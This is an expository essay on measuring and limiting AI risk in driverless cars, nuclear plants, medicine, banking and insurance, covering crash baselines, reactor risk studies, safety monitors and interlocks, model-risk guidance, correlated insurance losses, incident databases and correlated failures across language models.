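Kusano and colleagues work for Waymo, which also supplied the mileage data. The crash data came from reports that the US road safety regulator requires, so the company had less freedom to choose which crashes to count.

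The result depends on the human baseline, which the researchers matched to Waymo's taxis by location, road type and vehicle type. A national average would include long rural highways, where the taxis did not carry passengers.

People also leave many minor crashes unreported, while Waymo has to report its own. The regulator has estimated that police never hear of about 32% of injury crashes. If police record 2.7 human injury crashes per million miles and a driverless fleet has one, the fleet looks 63% safer. Correcting for unreported crashes raises the human figure to 4.0 and makes the fleet look 75% safer.

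Even a well-matched average for human drivers includes drunk drivers and old cars. Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues (2024), in *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?*, used insurance claims for a stricter comparison. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven cars in general and 90% fewer than recent models with modern safety features, so limiting the comparison to newer cars made little difference. Neither comparison was limited to sober, attentive drivers, though a cautious passenger might care most about that one.

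These 56.7 million miles provide very little evidence about deaths. Human drivers at the American average would cause about 0.6 deaths over that distance, so a fleet that was no safer would still have a better than even chance of causing none. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no worse than the human one.

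A large fleet can reach that distance, but its software may change along the way. The combined record shows how well the company has managed its fleet, but gives much weaker evidence about the latest software version.

Driverless cars can also fail together. *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), which the safety consultancy Adelard wrote for the UK's nuclear regulator, warns that spreading a task over many identical AI systems may bring little benefit if they share a fault. For example, 2,000 cars running the same model might all misread a new road sign on the same morning, which 2,000 human drivers would not do. An average crash rate from ordinary days doesn't show how much harm such a shared failure could cause.

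### Nuclear power: the 1975 study

Nuclear engineers usually measure exposure in reactor-years. Touzet and colleagues describe three levels of harm, calculated in turn: damage to the reactor core, a release of radioactive material, and the effects on people and the environment. Core damage is so rare that the record provides little evidence about any one design. The world's power reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years, and at least five cores have melted, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. That is roughly one meltdown per 4,000 reactor-years, but this average combines very different reactors.

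The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) was the first systematic attempt to calculate the risk of reactor accidents from the failure rates of parts that fail often enough to count. A team under Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology drew event trees that started with a failure such as a broken pipe and branched on whether the electric power, the emergency cooling and the containment building each worked. The team used fault trees to estimate the probability of failure at each branch.

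In a simplified, invented example, a pipe breaks once in 1,000 reactor-years and the emergency cooling then fails one time in 100, so the core melts once in 100,000 reactor-years. If the containment fails in one in ten of those accidents, a major release occurs once in a million reactor-years. Fault trees can show whether the cooling pumps and the containment's water sprays depend on the same power supply. If they do, the one-in-ten estimate is too low.

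Rasmussen's team estimated that a core would melt about once in 20,000 reactor-years. The study's summary also compared the danger from 100 reactors with the danger from meteorites. Critics objected that the team might have left out important accidents. Kaplan and Garrick answered this objection with their scenario called "other". In 1978, a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis supported the method but found that the study greatly understated its uncertainty, was hard to check, and had a misleading summary. The Commission withdrew its endorsement of the summary in January 1979.

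Two months later, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half of the core melted. Safety analysis had concentrated on the sudden break of a large pipe, but Rasmussen's team had found that small leaks and human errors contributed more to the risk than large breaks. The accident combined small failures of that kind, and the nuclear industry began to take the team's method much more seriously.

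The accident supported the team's method more than its estimate of one melted core in 20,000 reactor-years. American commercial reactors had run for roughly 500 reactor-years by then, so at the estimated rate the chance of a melted core that early was only about 2.5%. The team could have been unlucky, but it is at least as plausible that the estimated rate was too low. Trees can be useful for finding how an accident might happen even when the probabilities entered in them are poor.

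The US regulator now uses one core-damage accident in 10,000 reactor-years as a benchmark. In Britain, an operator must reduce risks until they are "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), even if it already meets a numerical target. That means adding safeguards until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit.

### Limiting an AI system in a nuclear plant

Both kinds of tree need a list of the ways each component can fail, such as a valve sticking open, sticking shut or leaking. Engineers can't write such a list for a neural network, and they may not even agree on whether a particular output is a failure. Adelard concludes that nobody is likely to establish enough confidence in the AI component itself, and that an operator will have to justify the whole system around it.

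It offers three arguments an operator could make. The plant may be safe whatever the AI does. Other equipment or people may stop the AI's mistakes from causing harm. Or the AI may prevent more serious risks than it creates, for example by sending a robot into a radioactive area instead of a person. An operator can use different arguments for different hazards.

How much the AI is allowed to do affects which arguments are realistic. Adelard distinguishes AI that only provides information, AI that gives advice, AI with limited control (for example over one valve), and fully autonomous AI. It recommends developing assurance methods for limited control before attempting full autonomy, and thinks it will usually be infeasible to justify letting the AI keep learning after installation.

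For AI whose mistakes could cause harm, Adelard describes three kinds of automatic monitor.

| Monitor | What it checks | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | Whether the inputs and surroundings are ones the AI was built for | Recognising an unfamiliar image may itself require machine learning |
| Health | Whether the AI's internal state suggests that it is uncertain | It usually depends on the model it is supposed to check |
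| Behaviour | Whether the outputs stay within limits known to be safe | Tight limits can remove the benefit of using AI |

The behaviour monitor is the most convincing of these, because it can be simple and separate from the AI. Suppose an AI adjusts a cooling valve to save energy, and engineers have shown that any setting between 40% and 60% open is safe. A mechanical stop prevents any other setting. The AI's failure rate then hardly matters for safety, and the engineers don't have to explain how the AI chooses a setting.

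Limiting an AI to a safe range of settings doesn't guarantee a safe sequence of them. Adelard notes that an AI sensitive to noise could make a steady signal oscillate, and a valve that swings from 40% to 60% every few seconds may wear out. Staying within the limits also doesn't show that the AI is worth having. Adelard points out that a random number generator could meet them too, so the operator still has to show that the AI does better than a conventional controller.

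If the limit is an electronic interlock instead of a mechanical stop, it can fail, so the AI's reliability matters again. Suppose the interlock fails to block one in 10,000 unsafe requests. If the AI requests an unsafe setting once a week, one will get through about every 190 years, compared with every 10,000 years if it makes such a request once a year.

Adelard is sceptical of treating an AI's stated confidence as a probability, and advises against relying heavily on monitors that try to detect unfamiliar data. It is more hopeful about tasks where AI is good at finding answers and conventional software can check them. If an AI proposes 1,000 designs for a component and 999 are useless, using it may still be justified if the checks reliably identify the good one.

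The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) has also tried out some of these ideas with industry. Its *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) reports on discussions of two applications in which AI interprets images. Part of this work concerned finding defects in manufactured components, a task much like the invented hospital's. Good manufacturing produces few defects to train the AI on, so developers may need artificial examples or data from elsewhere.

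ONR found no fundamental reason the proposed approaches would be incompatible with existing regulation. It considers established risk assessment methods still usable, but says the wider system will often need protection in case the AI fails. It also suggests extra safeguards may be appropriate during early operation, until people understand the risks better.

This evidence is encouraging but limited. The findings are not a formal regulatory position, and in some cases other steps in the work would catch some of the AI's mistakes. ONR sees signs that a suitable system design could make AI adequately safe in some applications, which is well short of approving an AI to control a reactor.

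### What can be counted and what has to be built in

The three sectors differ most in how long it would take to prove by experience alone that they meet their targets. The fleets in this table are invented, and each calculation assumes no failures and no design changes.

| Claim to support with 95% confidence | Exposure needed | Invented fleet | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No more than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles | 275 million miles | 2,500 cars, each driving 50,000 miles a year | 2.2 years |
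| Less than one catastrophic failure of a given kind per billion flight hours | 3 billion flight hours | 1,000 airliners, each flying 3,000 hours a year | 1,000 years |
| Less than one damaged core per 10,000 reactor-years | 30,000 reactor-years | 400 reactors | 75 years |

The table shows why a car company can reasonably base much of its safety argument on its crash record, once it has enough safeguards to begin driving. An aircraft manufacturer or a reactor operator can count component failures and near misses, but has to rely on design limits and independent safeguards for its final safety claim. The table doesn't rank the sectors by safety, because the harms are not equivalent.

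Independence then becomes the assumption that most needs checking, and AI makes it harder to check. Suppose an operator uses one neural network to control a machine and a second to monitor it, and each makes a dangerous mistake once in 1,000 hours. If the mistakes are independent, both networks fail in the same hour once in a million hours. If both were trained on the same data and one in ten of their mistakes comes from a gap in that data, both fail about once in 10,000 hours. A mechanical stop on the valve would not share that gap, because it isn't trained on data. Adelard notes that training the networks on different subsets of the data may provide some diversity, but that the effect is unpredictable and that this doesn't help if the data or the requirements are wrong.

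## Risk models for AI in medicine, banking and insurance

Hospitals, banks and insurers deal with losses every week, as patients get worse, borrowers stop paying and policyholders make claims. They can therefore count much more of the harm they are trying to prevent than nuclear engineers can, who plan for accidents that may never happen. But AI can make last year's losses a poor guide to how many to expect next year.

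| | Medicine | Banking | Insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Injury, or treatment that comes too late | Financial loss | Claims that exceed premiums and capital |
| Unit of exposure | One patient, or one use of a device | One loan, or the amount lent | One policy for one year |
| Data | Studies and incident reports, often with a long delay | Large records of repayments and defaults | Very few AI claims |
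| Tolerated level | Set by the manufacturer and weighed against the benefit | Mostly set by the bank | In the EU and UK, enough capital for all but the worst year in 200 |
| What AI changes | Error rates differ between sites and versions | Some outputs are text or actions, not estimates | One fault can affect many customers at once |

### Medicine: the same device at a different hospital

ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, requires a manufacturer to decide what risk is acceptable before it estimates any. The manufacturer then lists the hazards and estimates how likely and how severe the resulting harm would be. To reduce a risk, it has to try safer design first, then protective measures such as alarms, and only then warnings and training, which depend on people paying attention. If a risk is still too high and reducing it further isn't practicable, the manufacturer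 can try to show that the medical benefit outweighs it. After the product goes on sale, the manufacturer has to keep collecting information and correct its estimates.

ISO's guidance splits the probability of harm into two parts:

*P*(harm) = *P₁* × *P₂*

*P₁* is the probability that a hazardous situation occurs, and *P₂* is the probability that it then leads to harm. In the invented X-ray model, the software misses 6.5% of urgent X-rays (*P₁*), and radiologists then read 20% of the missed ones too late (*P₂*).

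In 2023, the standards bodies BSI and AAMI published BS/AAMI 34971, which gives guidance on applying ISO 14971 to machine learning. It keeps the ISO 14971 process and adds causes of harm to look for, such as unrepresentative data, users who trust the output too much, and systems that change during use. Neither document gives a number for acceptable risk.

With machine learning, *P₁* can vary a lot between hospitals. The American company Epic, which sells electronic health records, supplied hundreds of hospitals with a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. When Wong, Otles and colleagues tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine, they found an AUROC of 0.63 (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, 2021).

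At the cut-off the researchers tested, the model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the 2,552 with sepsis. Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis, so staff would have had to examine about eight patients to find one case. Doctors had already recognised many of the flagged cases. Only 183 of the 2,552 sepsis cases were ones that the model flagged and doctors had not treated with antibiotics in time.

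The study covered only one hospital system, and part of the gap between Epic's figures and the researchers' may come from their different definitions of sepsis. But a hospital that had put Epic's figures into its risk model would have expected far more benefit than Michigan's patients could have received. Epic later revised its sepsis model and recommended that hospitals train it on their own patients' data.

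#### Updating a model after approval

Retraining for each hospital creates a regulatory problem because each retrained version is a changed device. In the US, a manufacturer normally needs a new review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since 2022, the law has allowed manufacturers to ask the FDA to approve a "predetermined change control plan" in advance. According to FDA guidance from December 2024, revised in August 2025, the plan has to describe the changes, the method for making and testing them, and their likely benefits and risks.

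Suppose the maker of a sepsis model has an approved plan to retrain it for each hospital, provided that every new version catches at least 60% of cases and flags no more than 10% of patients in a local test. A version that catches 65% and flags 8% can go into use without another review, but one that catches only 55% can't. The plan wouldn't cover a version for a different disease, because it can't change the device's intended use.

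The UK regulator, the MHRA, agreed joint principles for such plans with its American and Canadian counterparts in 2023, but these do not by themselves give manufacturers a legal route like the American one. Under existing British rules, a manufacturer whose device needed outside approval must take significant changes back to the approving body. Since June 2025, manufacturers in Great Britain have also had to monitor devices more actively after sale and report serious incidents within 15 days.

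Both countries' rules rely on somebody noticing when a device does harm. If the software misses a case of sepsis and the patient dies, the death may look like an ordinary death from infection, and nobody will report it as a software failure without going back to check the software's score.

#### Utah's prescribing pilot

On 5 October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) describes the safeguards. The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the AI's decisions for the next 400 after they are made, and then checks a weekly sample.

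If the physician finds no errors in the first 100 prescriptions, the 3/*n* rule gives an upper limit of about 3% on the error rate, with 95% confidence. If there are still none after 500, the limit is about 0.6%. These limits hold only if the physician notices every error, which is doubtful if the physician sees the AI's choice first.

An error rate of 0.6% could be acceptable for a cream that irritates the skin, but not for a drug that can cause serious injury. Much of the safety therefore comes from the short list, which limits how severe a mistake can be. Severe mistakes are still possible, since some acne creams are unsuitable during pregnancy. If one patient in 2,000 had a serious reaction, there would be a 78% chance of seeing none among the first 500 patients.

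The reviews also check decisions rather than results. Acne treatments commonly take two or three months to work. If the pilot treated 500 patients in its first month, close review would end before anyone knew whether the early prescriptions had helped.

The weekly sample would take longer to catch a small problem than a large one. Suppose it contains 20 prescriptions. If an update raised the error rate to 5%, the physician would have a 64% chance of seeing an error in the first week. If the rate rose to only 1%, the chance would be 18%, and the first error would appear after five or six weeks on average.

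### Banking: plenty of losses to learn from

An invented bank lends £10,000 to each of 100,000 customers. Its model predicts that 2% will default, and the bank loses 60% of each loan that does. The expected loss is

100,000 × 0.02 × £6,000 = £12 million

If the model is wrong and 3% default, the loss is £18 million. The extra £6 million comes from model risk, the risk of loss from a model that is wrong or misused. The bank could lose the same amount by using an accurate model on the wrong customers, for example by applying a model for salaried employees to people who have just started a business.

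SR 11-7, which the Federal Reserve and another bank regulator issued in 2011, was the main American guidance on model risk in banking until 17 April 2026. Three agencies then replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which they expect to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets. A bank's risk from a model depends on how likely the model is to be wrong, how much business relies on it, and what the bank uses it for. The agencies also want banks to consider models together, because several may share the same data or assumptions.

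#### Development, validation and monitoring

Developers first state the model's purpose, then choose data and test the result. The agencies mention two kinds of test. In an out-of-sample test, the invented bank might train its model on 80% of the loans it made from 2019 to 2023 and test it on the other 20%. In an out-of-time test, it would train the model on all of those loans and test it on loans from 2024. The out-of-time test is harder because the economy has had time to change, just as testing a medical model on patients from a new hospital is harder than testing it on more patients from the old one.

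People who can judge the model objectively then validate it, normally before the bank first uses it. They check whether the design and assumptions make sense and compare predictions with what happened. The agencies call this kind of criticism "effective challenge" and require the critics to have expertise, enough independence to be objective, and enough standing to get the model changed. Standing matters because the head of lending could otherwise ignore a validator's finding that, for example, the model fails for the self-employed.

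After that, the bank monitors the model for as long as it is in use. Under the 2011 guidance, banks were to review each model at least once a year. The new guidance lets the frequency vary with the model's purpose, how often it changes and practical constraints. The agencies say they won't criticise a bank merely for not following the guidance. They can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law that result from poor management of model risk.

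Monitoring works well in banking because losses are common. If 2,000 of the invented bank's customers default in a year, the 95% confidence interval for the default rate is only 1.91% to 2.09%, assuming that defaults are independent. They aren't independent in a recession, when many people lose their jobs together, so a precise estimate from a good year can be badly wrong for a recession year. The bank never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid, so it has the least data on the people a new model might start to accept.

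Regulators have set a numerical test for banks' models of trading losses. Under the international Basel rules, a bank forecasts a daily loss that it should exceed on only one day in 100. This forecast is called "value at risk", an idea that Enríquez adapted to AI. If the model is accurate, losses should exceed the forecast on two or three of 250 trading days. Up to four such days bring no penalty, five or more can raise the capital that the bank must hold, and at ten the regulator presumes that the model is faulty.

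Even this test can give the wrong result. An accurate model has an 11% chance of producing five or more losses above its limit in a year, enough to trigger a penalty. A model whose limit is exceeded on 2% of days, twice as often as it should be, has a 44% chance of passing without a penalty.

#### Generative AI is outside the new guidance

A footnote in SR 26-2 excludes generative AI and AI agents as "novel and rapidly evolving", but the guidance applies to other AI models. For example, it covers a neural network that scores loan applications but not a generative chatbot that answers borrowers' questions. The agencies still expect a bank to use its general risk management to decide what controls the chatbot needs.

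There is a technical reason to treat them separately. The agencies define a model as something that turns data into quantitative estimates. A bank can compare a predicted default rate with actual defaults, but a chatbot's explanation of a customer's options has no single outcome to compare it with, so somebody has to read the replies and decide which are wrong.

The exclusion left banks without specific guidance on the AI that was changing fastest. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion piece in American Banker, complained that bankers would have to sort out many of the problems themselves. The OCC (2026), which regulates America's national banks, said in the bulletin accompanying its version of the guidance that it planned a public request for information that would include generative and agentic AI.

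In the autumn, the OCC (2026) published a framework for its examiners that does address these systems. Following an executive order, it calls AI "Super Intelligence", but it uses the term for ordinary AI as well as more advanced systems. Its central idea is that controls could become stricter as the consequences of failure grow, however simple the technology. A basic program that can make payments may be riskier than a sophisticated language model that only drafts internal documents.

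The OCC also does not require banks to add up their AI risks across categories. That saves work, but it could hide a problem that banks should look for in conventional models under the April guidance. If a bank uses one company's language model to check for fraud, answer customers and help assess loans, a single faulty update could disrupt all three, even though the risk might look modest in each of three separate reports.

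#### What the UK regulator found

The UK has no AI-specific rules for financial firms. Its Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) applies existing rules, such as the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to aim for good outcomes for their retail customers. The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026), published on 19 October, gives examples of good and poor practice from its supervision, contact with the industry and AI testing programmes. A summary by the law firm Latham & Watkins, in LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026), lists three main subjects: the treatment of customers, especially vulnerable ones; governance and accountability; and firms' ability to cope with disruption.

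According to a press alert reproduced in *Data Quality for AI Governance* (Wraight, 2026), the FCA found that firms were adopting AI faster than they were learning to govern it. The alert mentions weak oversight, unclear accountability and gaps in monitoring. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* expect enforcement after the regulator found failings at more than 200 companies.

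The findings are better evidence of which controls are often missing than of how much harm results. The number of companies is large, but it is not a failure rate and doesn't show how serious the failings were or whether they cost customers money.

They may also leave firms unsure what to do. David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, argues in Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026) that firms can learn little from the findings about what the regulator expects. In discussions reported in QA Financial's *BoE sharpens focus on AI governance and testing in financial services*, some firms also suggested that their current approach to model risk might not be sustainable as autonomous systems spread.

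In November, the FCA followed up with *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which sets out expectations for AI agents and also addresses technology providers and social media platforms. According to Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026), the regulator reminded firms that their obligations stay with the business and its senior managers. A bank that buys an agent from a vendor therefore keeps its regulatory duties, though it may be able to insure against some of the cost of a mistake.

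### Insurance: when every customer has the same fault

An insurer starts with frequency, the number of claims it expects, and severity, the cost of each. Suppose 1,000 companies want cover for mistakes by their AI systems. Each has a 1% chance of a claim in a year, and the insurer pays out £1 million per claim. It expects ten claims, or £10 million, so it needs £10,000 from each customer before expenses and profit.

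The insurer also needs capital for years with more claims than average. EU and UK insurers must be able to cover all but the worst year in 200. If the claims are independent, that means being able to pay 19 claims, which requires about £9 million on top of the premiums. If investors want a return of 6% a year on that money, each premium rises by £540.

Now suppose half of the customers use the same AI model. In an ordinary year, the 1,000 customers make only five claims, but once a century a fault in the shared model causes all 500 of its users to make a claim. The long-run average is still about ten claims a year.

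| | Independent faults | Shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Average claims per year | 10 | About 10 |
| Claims in a typical year | 10 | 5 |
| Claims to prepare for (1 year in 200) | 19 | About 500 |
| Capital beyond premiums | £9 million | About £490 million |
| Premium per customer, with a 6% return on capital | About £10,500 | About £39,000 |

Correlation nearly quadruples the premium, although the average number of claims is the same. A bad year would cost the insurer as much as 50 years of the basic £10,000 premiums.

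The insurer's own records would probably not show the shared fault, because there is a 90% chance that ten years would pass without it. In that case, the records would show about five claims a year, and a competitor that relied on them could charge a basic premium of £5,000 and win all the business.

Payout limits are the simplest protection. If the insurer pays at most £100,000 per customer, the shared fault costs it £50 million instead of £500 million, though a customer with a £1 million loss must cover the remaining £900,000. The insurer could also limit the total it pays for all claims from one model's failure, or refuse new customers who use a model that is already common among its policyholders.

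Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times in November 2025 that insurers could pay a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not 1,000 or 10,000 losses from one AI provider's mistake.

#### Exclusions and covers

Many older business policies don't mention AI, which leaves insurers and policyholders unsure whether the policies cover AI mistakes. Some insurers have responded with exclusions. Since January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, has offered optional clauses that remove generative AI from general liability cover. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a much broader exclusion for some types of policy, which applies to any actual or alleged use of AI. Under wording that broad, a company might lose cover for an employee's mistake in a letter because an AI tool had drafted it.

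Other insurers sell cover specifically for AI. The reinsurer Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018. In 2025, Armilla, a company that assesses AI systems, launched a policy with insurers at Lloyd's of London that covers legal claims when an AI tool underperforms. Armilla gives the example of a chatbot that once gave correct information 95% of the time but now does so only 85% of the time.

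This kind of cover needs an agreed test. If the parties check 100 replies, they might count ten or more errors as underperformance. A chatbot that is still 95% accurate would then have a 3% chance of failing, and one that has dropped to 85% would have a 94% chance. That is a workable trigger, but customers need to know that a policy that pays only for a drop in performance would not cover a single very expensive mistake by a chatbot that stays at 95%.

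Nobody has enough claims yet to tell whether the prices are right. American Banker cites a report by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re and MIT, which found that US lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% from 2021 to 2025 and that standard policies leave significant gaps. The percentage doesn't show how many lawsuits there were, since a rise from 9 to 97 would also produce it. A lawsuit also may not lead to an insured loss, because the defendant may win or have no cover. The figure supports the view that claims are coming, but insurers can't use it to estimate their number or size.

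### How soon each sector would notice a change

If the failure rate of the invented bank's AI system doubled overnight, monthly defaults would rise from about 167 to 333, far more than chance would explain. Lenders usually count a loan as in default after 90 days without payment, so the bank would take about four months to detect the change. By then it would have approved four months of bad loans, and fraudsters or borrowers might have changed their behaviour again.

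In a prescribing scheme where a physician makes 20 checks a week, if the error rate rose from 1% to 2%, the physician would find about 21 errors a year instead of about 10. The physician might need most of a year to be confident that the rate had changed, and some patients' injuries could take longer than that to appear.

The insurer with the shared model would see its ordinary claims rise from five a year to ten. If it investigated whenever it received ten or more in a year, it would have a 3% chance of a false alarm in a normal year and only a 54% chance of noticing the doubling in the first year. It could not detect the shared fault from earlier claims, because the 500 claims that fault causes would arrive together. To identify that risk in advance, it has to ask every customer which AI model they use, and ask again at each renewal.

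## Research that sector risk models still need

The insurer with the shared model can ask its customers which AI they use, but it cannot look up how often that AI fails. Risk models in the other sectors have similar gaps. Nobody has collected some of the figures they need, and some of the figures already in use have not been checked.

### Incidents without a denominator

Public databases of AI incidents are a poor source of failure rates because they include a failure only if somebody notices it, realises that AI played a part and makes it public. The AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor mainly collect news reports, so they would miss a case in which the invented hospital's software puts a collapsed lung at the bottom of the list but a radiologist happens to open the X-ray ten minutes later. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) also notes that such databases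 mostly hold high-level facts, which are enough to sort incidents into types.

Recorded failures are not typical of all failures. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, warns that media coverage favours large, English-speaking companies. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which examined 1,331 incidents involving children, says slow harms such as emotional dependence are probably undercounted because they rarely produce a single event to report. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) gives each event one record however many victims it had, and states that its counts don't estimate how common failures are. The bias can also change over time. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) suggests that public interest in AI increases reporting, while failures attract less coverage as AI becomes routine.

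To turn reports into a rate, an analyst needs two more numbers:

failure rate = reports / (share of failures reported × number of uses)

Suppose the databases hold 30 incidents for one vendor's X-ray software and ten for another's, so the first product looks three times as bad. Hospitals have used the first on 3 million X-rays and the second on 200,000, which makes 10 and 50 reports per million, so now the second looks five times as bad. If one in ten of the first product's failures becomes public, and half of the second's, both products fail 100 times per million X-rays.

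In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) tried to separate use from harm among Americans who talk to chatbots about suicide or self-harm. They counted a conversation as harmful if the chatbot encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them. Matching entries in the OECD monitor rose from eight in 2024 to 77 in 2025, though many were duplicates or general articles. They estimated that harmful conversations rose from 2.4 million to 4 million while all relevant conversations rose from about 4 million to 12 million, so the harmful share fell from 60% to 33%.

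That fall is less certain than it looks, because Mengesha and colleagues took the harmful share from OpenAI's figures on how its models answered a set of challenging conversations, then applied it to chatbots in general. They had no count of bad replies in ordinary use, so the improvement is only in one company's test results. They give a probability of only 58.6% to their conclusion that use rose while harm per use fell.

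New reporting laws will help count serious incidents, but Mengesha and colleagues point out that the EU AI Act doesn't oblige authorities to combine or publish the reports. Even a complete list of serious incidents would not include the number of uses, which is needed to calculate an incident rate.

A registry of uses would supply both missing numbers. Fifty hospitals like the hypothetical one could log every X-ray with the software version, the score and the final diagnosis. Radiologists would also re-read a random sample of X-rays that nobody had complained about, to estimate what share of failures goes unreported. In a year, the registry would record 20,000 cases of collapsed lung. If the software missed 600 of them, the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate would be about 2.8% to 3.2%, narrow enough to reveal a bad update.

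Road transport and banking could do this first, because driverless car companies already record miles and banks already record loans. Aviation is ahead in reporting near misses. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) contrasts aviation's mature confidential reporting with the less standardised practice in healthcare AI, and recommends getting audit data directly from the organisations that use the systems.

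### From test scores to outcomes

Even a perfect registry comes too late for someone deciding whether to deploy a system, who has to rely on test scores. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) lists the link between such scores and real-world harm as an unsolved problem. Existing studies mostly compare one model's scores with its results in one place, as the Michigan sepsis study did. This can show that a score was wrong, but not whether better scores generally lead to better results. OpenAI's comparison of forecasts with later traffic comes closer, but it measured misbehaviour rather than harm.

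A proper test needs many places. Suppose 40 hospitals take part:

1. They all install the same version with the same cut-off. Each tests it on 400 of its own old X-rays of collapsed lungs.
2. Researchers publish a predicted miss rate for each hospital.
3. For a year, the software scores every new X-ray without changing the reading order. Radiologists who can't see the scores decide which X-rays were urgent.
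4. The hospitals then switch the software on in random order, and researchers count late treatments before and after.

Without the silent year, hospitals with bad test results would refuse to install the software, and the study would include only those where the test had gone well. The silent year also gives the researchers a baseline for judging the local test, which is useful only if it predicts the misses better than assuming the same average rate at every hospital.

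Chance alone will keep test results from matching outcomes perfectly. If hospitals' true miss rates average 5% with a standard deviation of two percentage points, and each test and each year's count covers 400 X-rays, the expected correlation between test and outcome is at most about 0.77. With 100 X-rays in each, the limit drops to 0.46, and a good test could easily look useless. The estimate is also less precise with fewer hospitals. A correlation of 0.77 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.60 to 0.87 with 40 hospitals, but 0.27 to 0.94 with ten.

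The full design best suits medicine. A large bank could run a less demanding version now, since its files may already contain years of validation reports and records of the defaults that followed.

### Failures that coincide

Separate tests of a system and its backup can't show whether their failures are independent. Vendors seldom publish case-by-case results, so outsiders can't check whether different products fail on the same cases.

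Researchers have begun to do this with language models, whose answers are easy to collect. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had 12 models write programs for 224 problems. The programs failed the same tests far more often than independence would predict. A majority vote of five programs raised the share of fully correct results from 0.88 to 0.91, only 44% of the gain that independence would have allowed. When all the programs came from one model, voting achieved less than 30% of the possible gain. Part of this overlap in failures arises because some tests are harder than others, but it makes the vote less reliable whatever its cause.

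Buying models from different companies only partly reduces the risk of shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied over 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. Agreement was higher between models from the same company and between more accurate models, even those from different companies. If that pattern continues, better models will make fewer errors, but a larger proportion of those errors will be shared.

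Measuring how often pairs of monitors fail together is also not enough to show how often all of them do. Suppose three monitors each miss 100 of 1,000 cases, and every pair has 20 misses in common. All three fail together on 20 cases if every pair shares the same 20, but never if each pair shares a different 20. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) found that 67 models all failed on 5.2% of mathematics problems, while the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. The result rests on 17 problems, and either a shared blind spot or a few errors in the answer key would explain it.

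Some published measures of dependence between models do not distinguish shared errors from other agreement. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) reports that five models' votes were equivalent to about 1.6 independent votes. By the same formula, five models that were always right would count as only one vote, because they would always agree. A risk model needs data on how much the models' failures overlap. If those data are too expensive to collect, a possible screening test comes from *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), which found that similarity in how 38 models produced their outputs predicted which ones failed together.

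The best study for a sector would run competing products on the same new cases and publish every case that more than one of them got wrong, along with each product's base model and main data sources. Insurers have the strongest motive to pay for it. Nuclear engineers could run the same kind of test on an AI controller and its monitor using recorded plant data, without connecting either to a reactor.

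### People who follow the system's errors

Human reviewers can also fail when the system fails. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), a language model raised 46 physicians' accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. When physicians judged that a source supported the model's advice, they adopted correct advice more often (77% versus 34%) but resisted wrong advice much less often (35% versus 92%). Some may have judged a source supportive because they already believed the answer.

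In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts gave up a correct judgement because of wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or 7%. A risk model needs the share among cases where the AI was wrong and the expert had been right. That share must be higher, because the 560 assessments include cases in which the AI was right. Time pressure didn't make these reversals more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger.

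People may also fail to notice that a system is getting worse. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, only six of 48 participants reported noticing that the AI's reliability had declined, and only 18 did when asked directly. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) looked at 122 items on which a model had low confidence, where a person's judgement should be most valuable. Seeing the model's top answers helped people when the model was right and made no meaningful difference when it was wrong. This imbalance did not appear when people solved parts of the task without seeing the model's answers.

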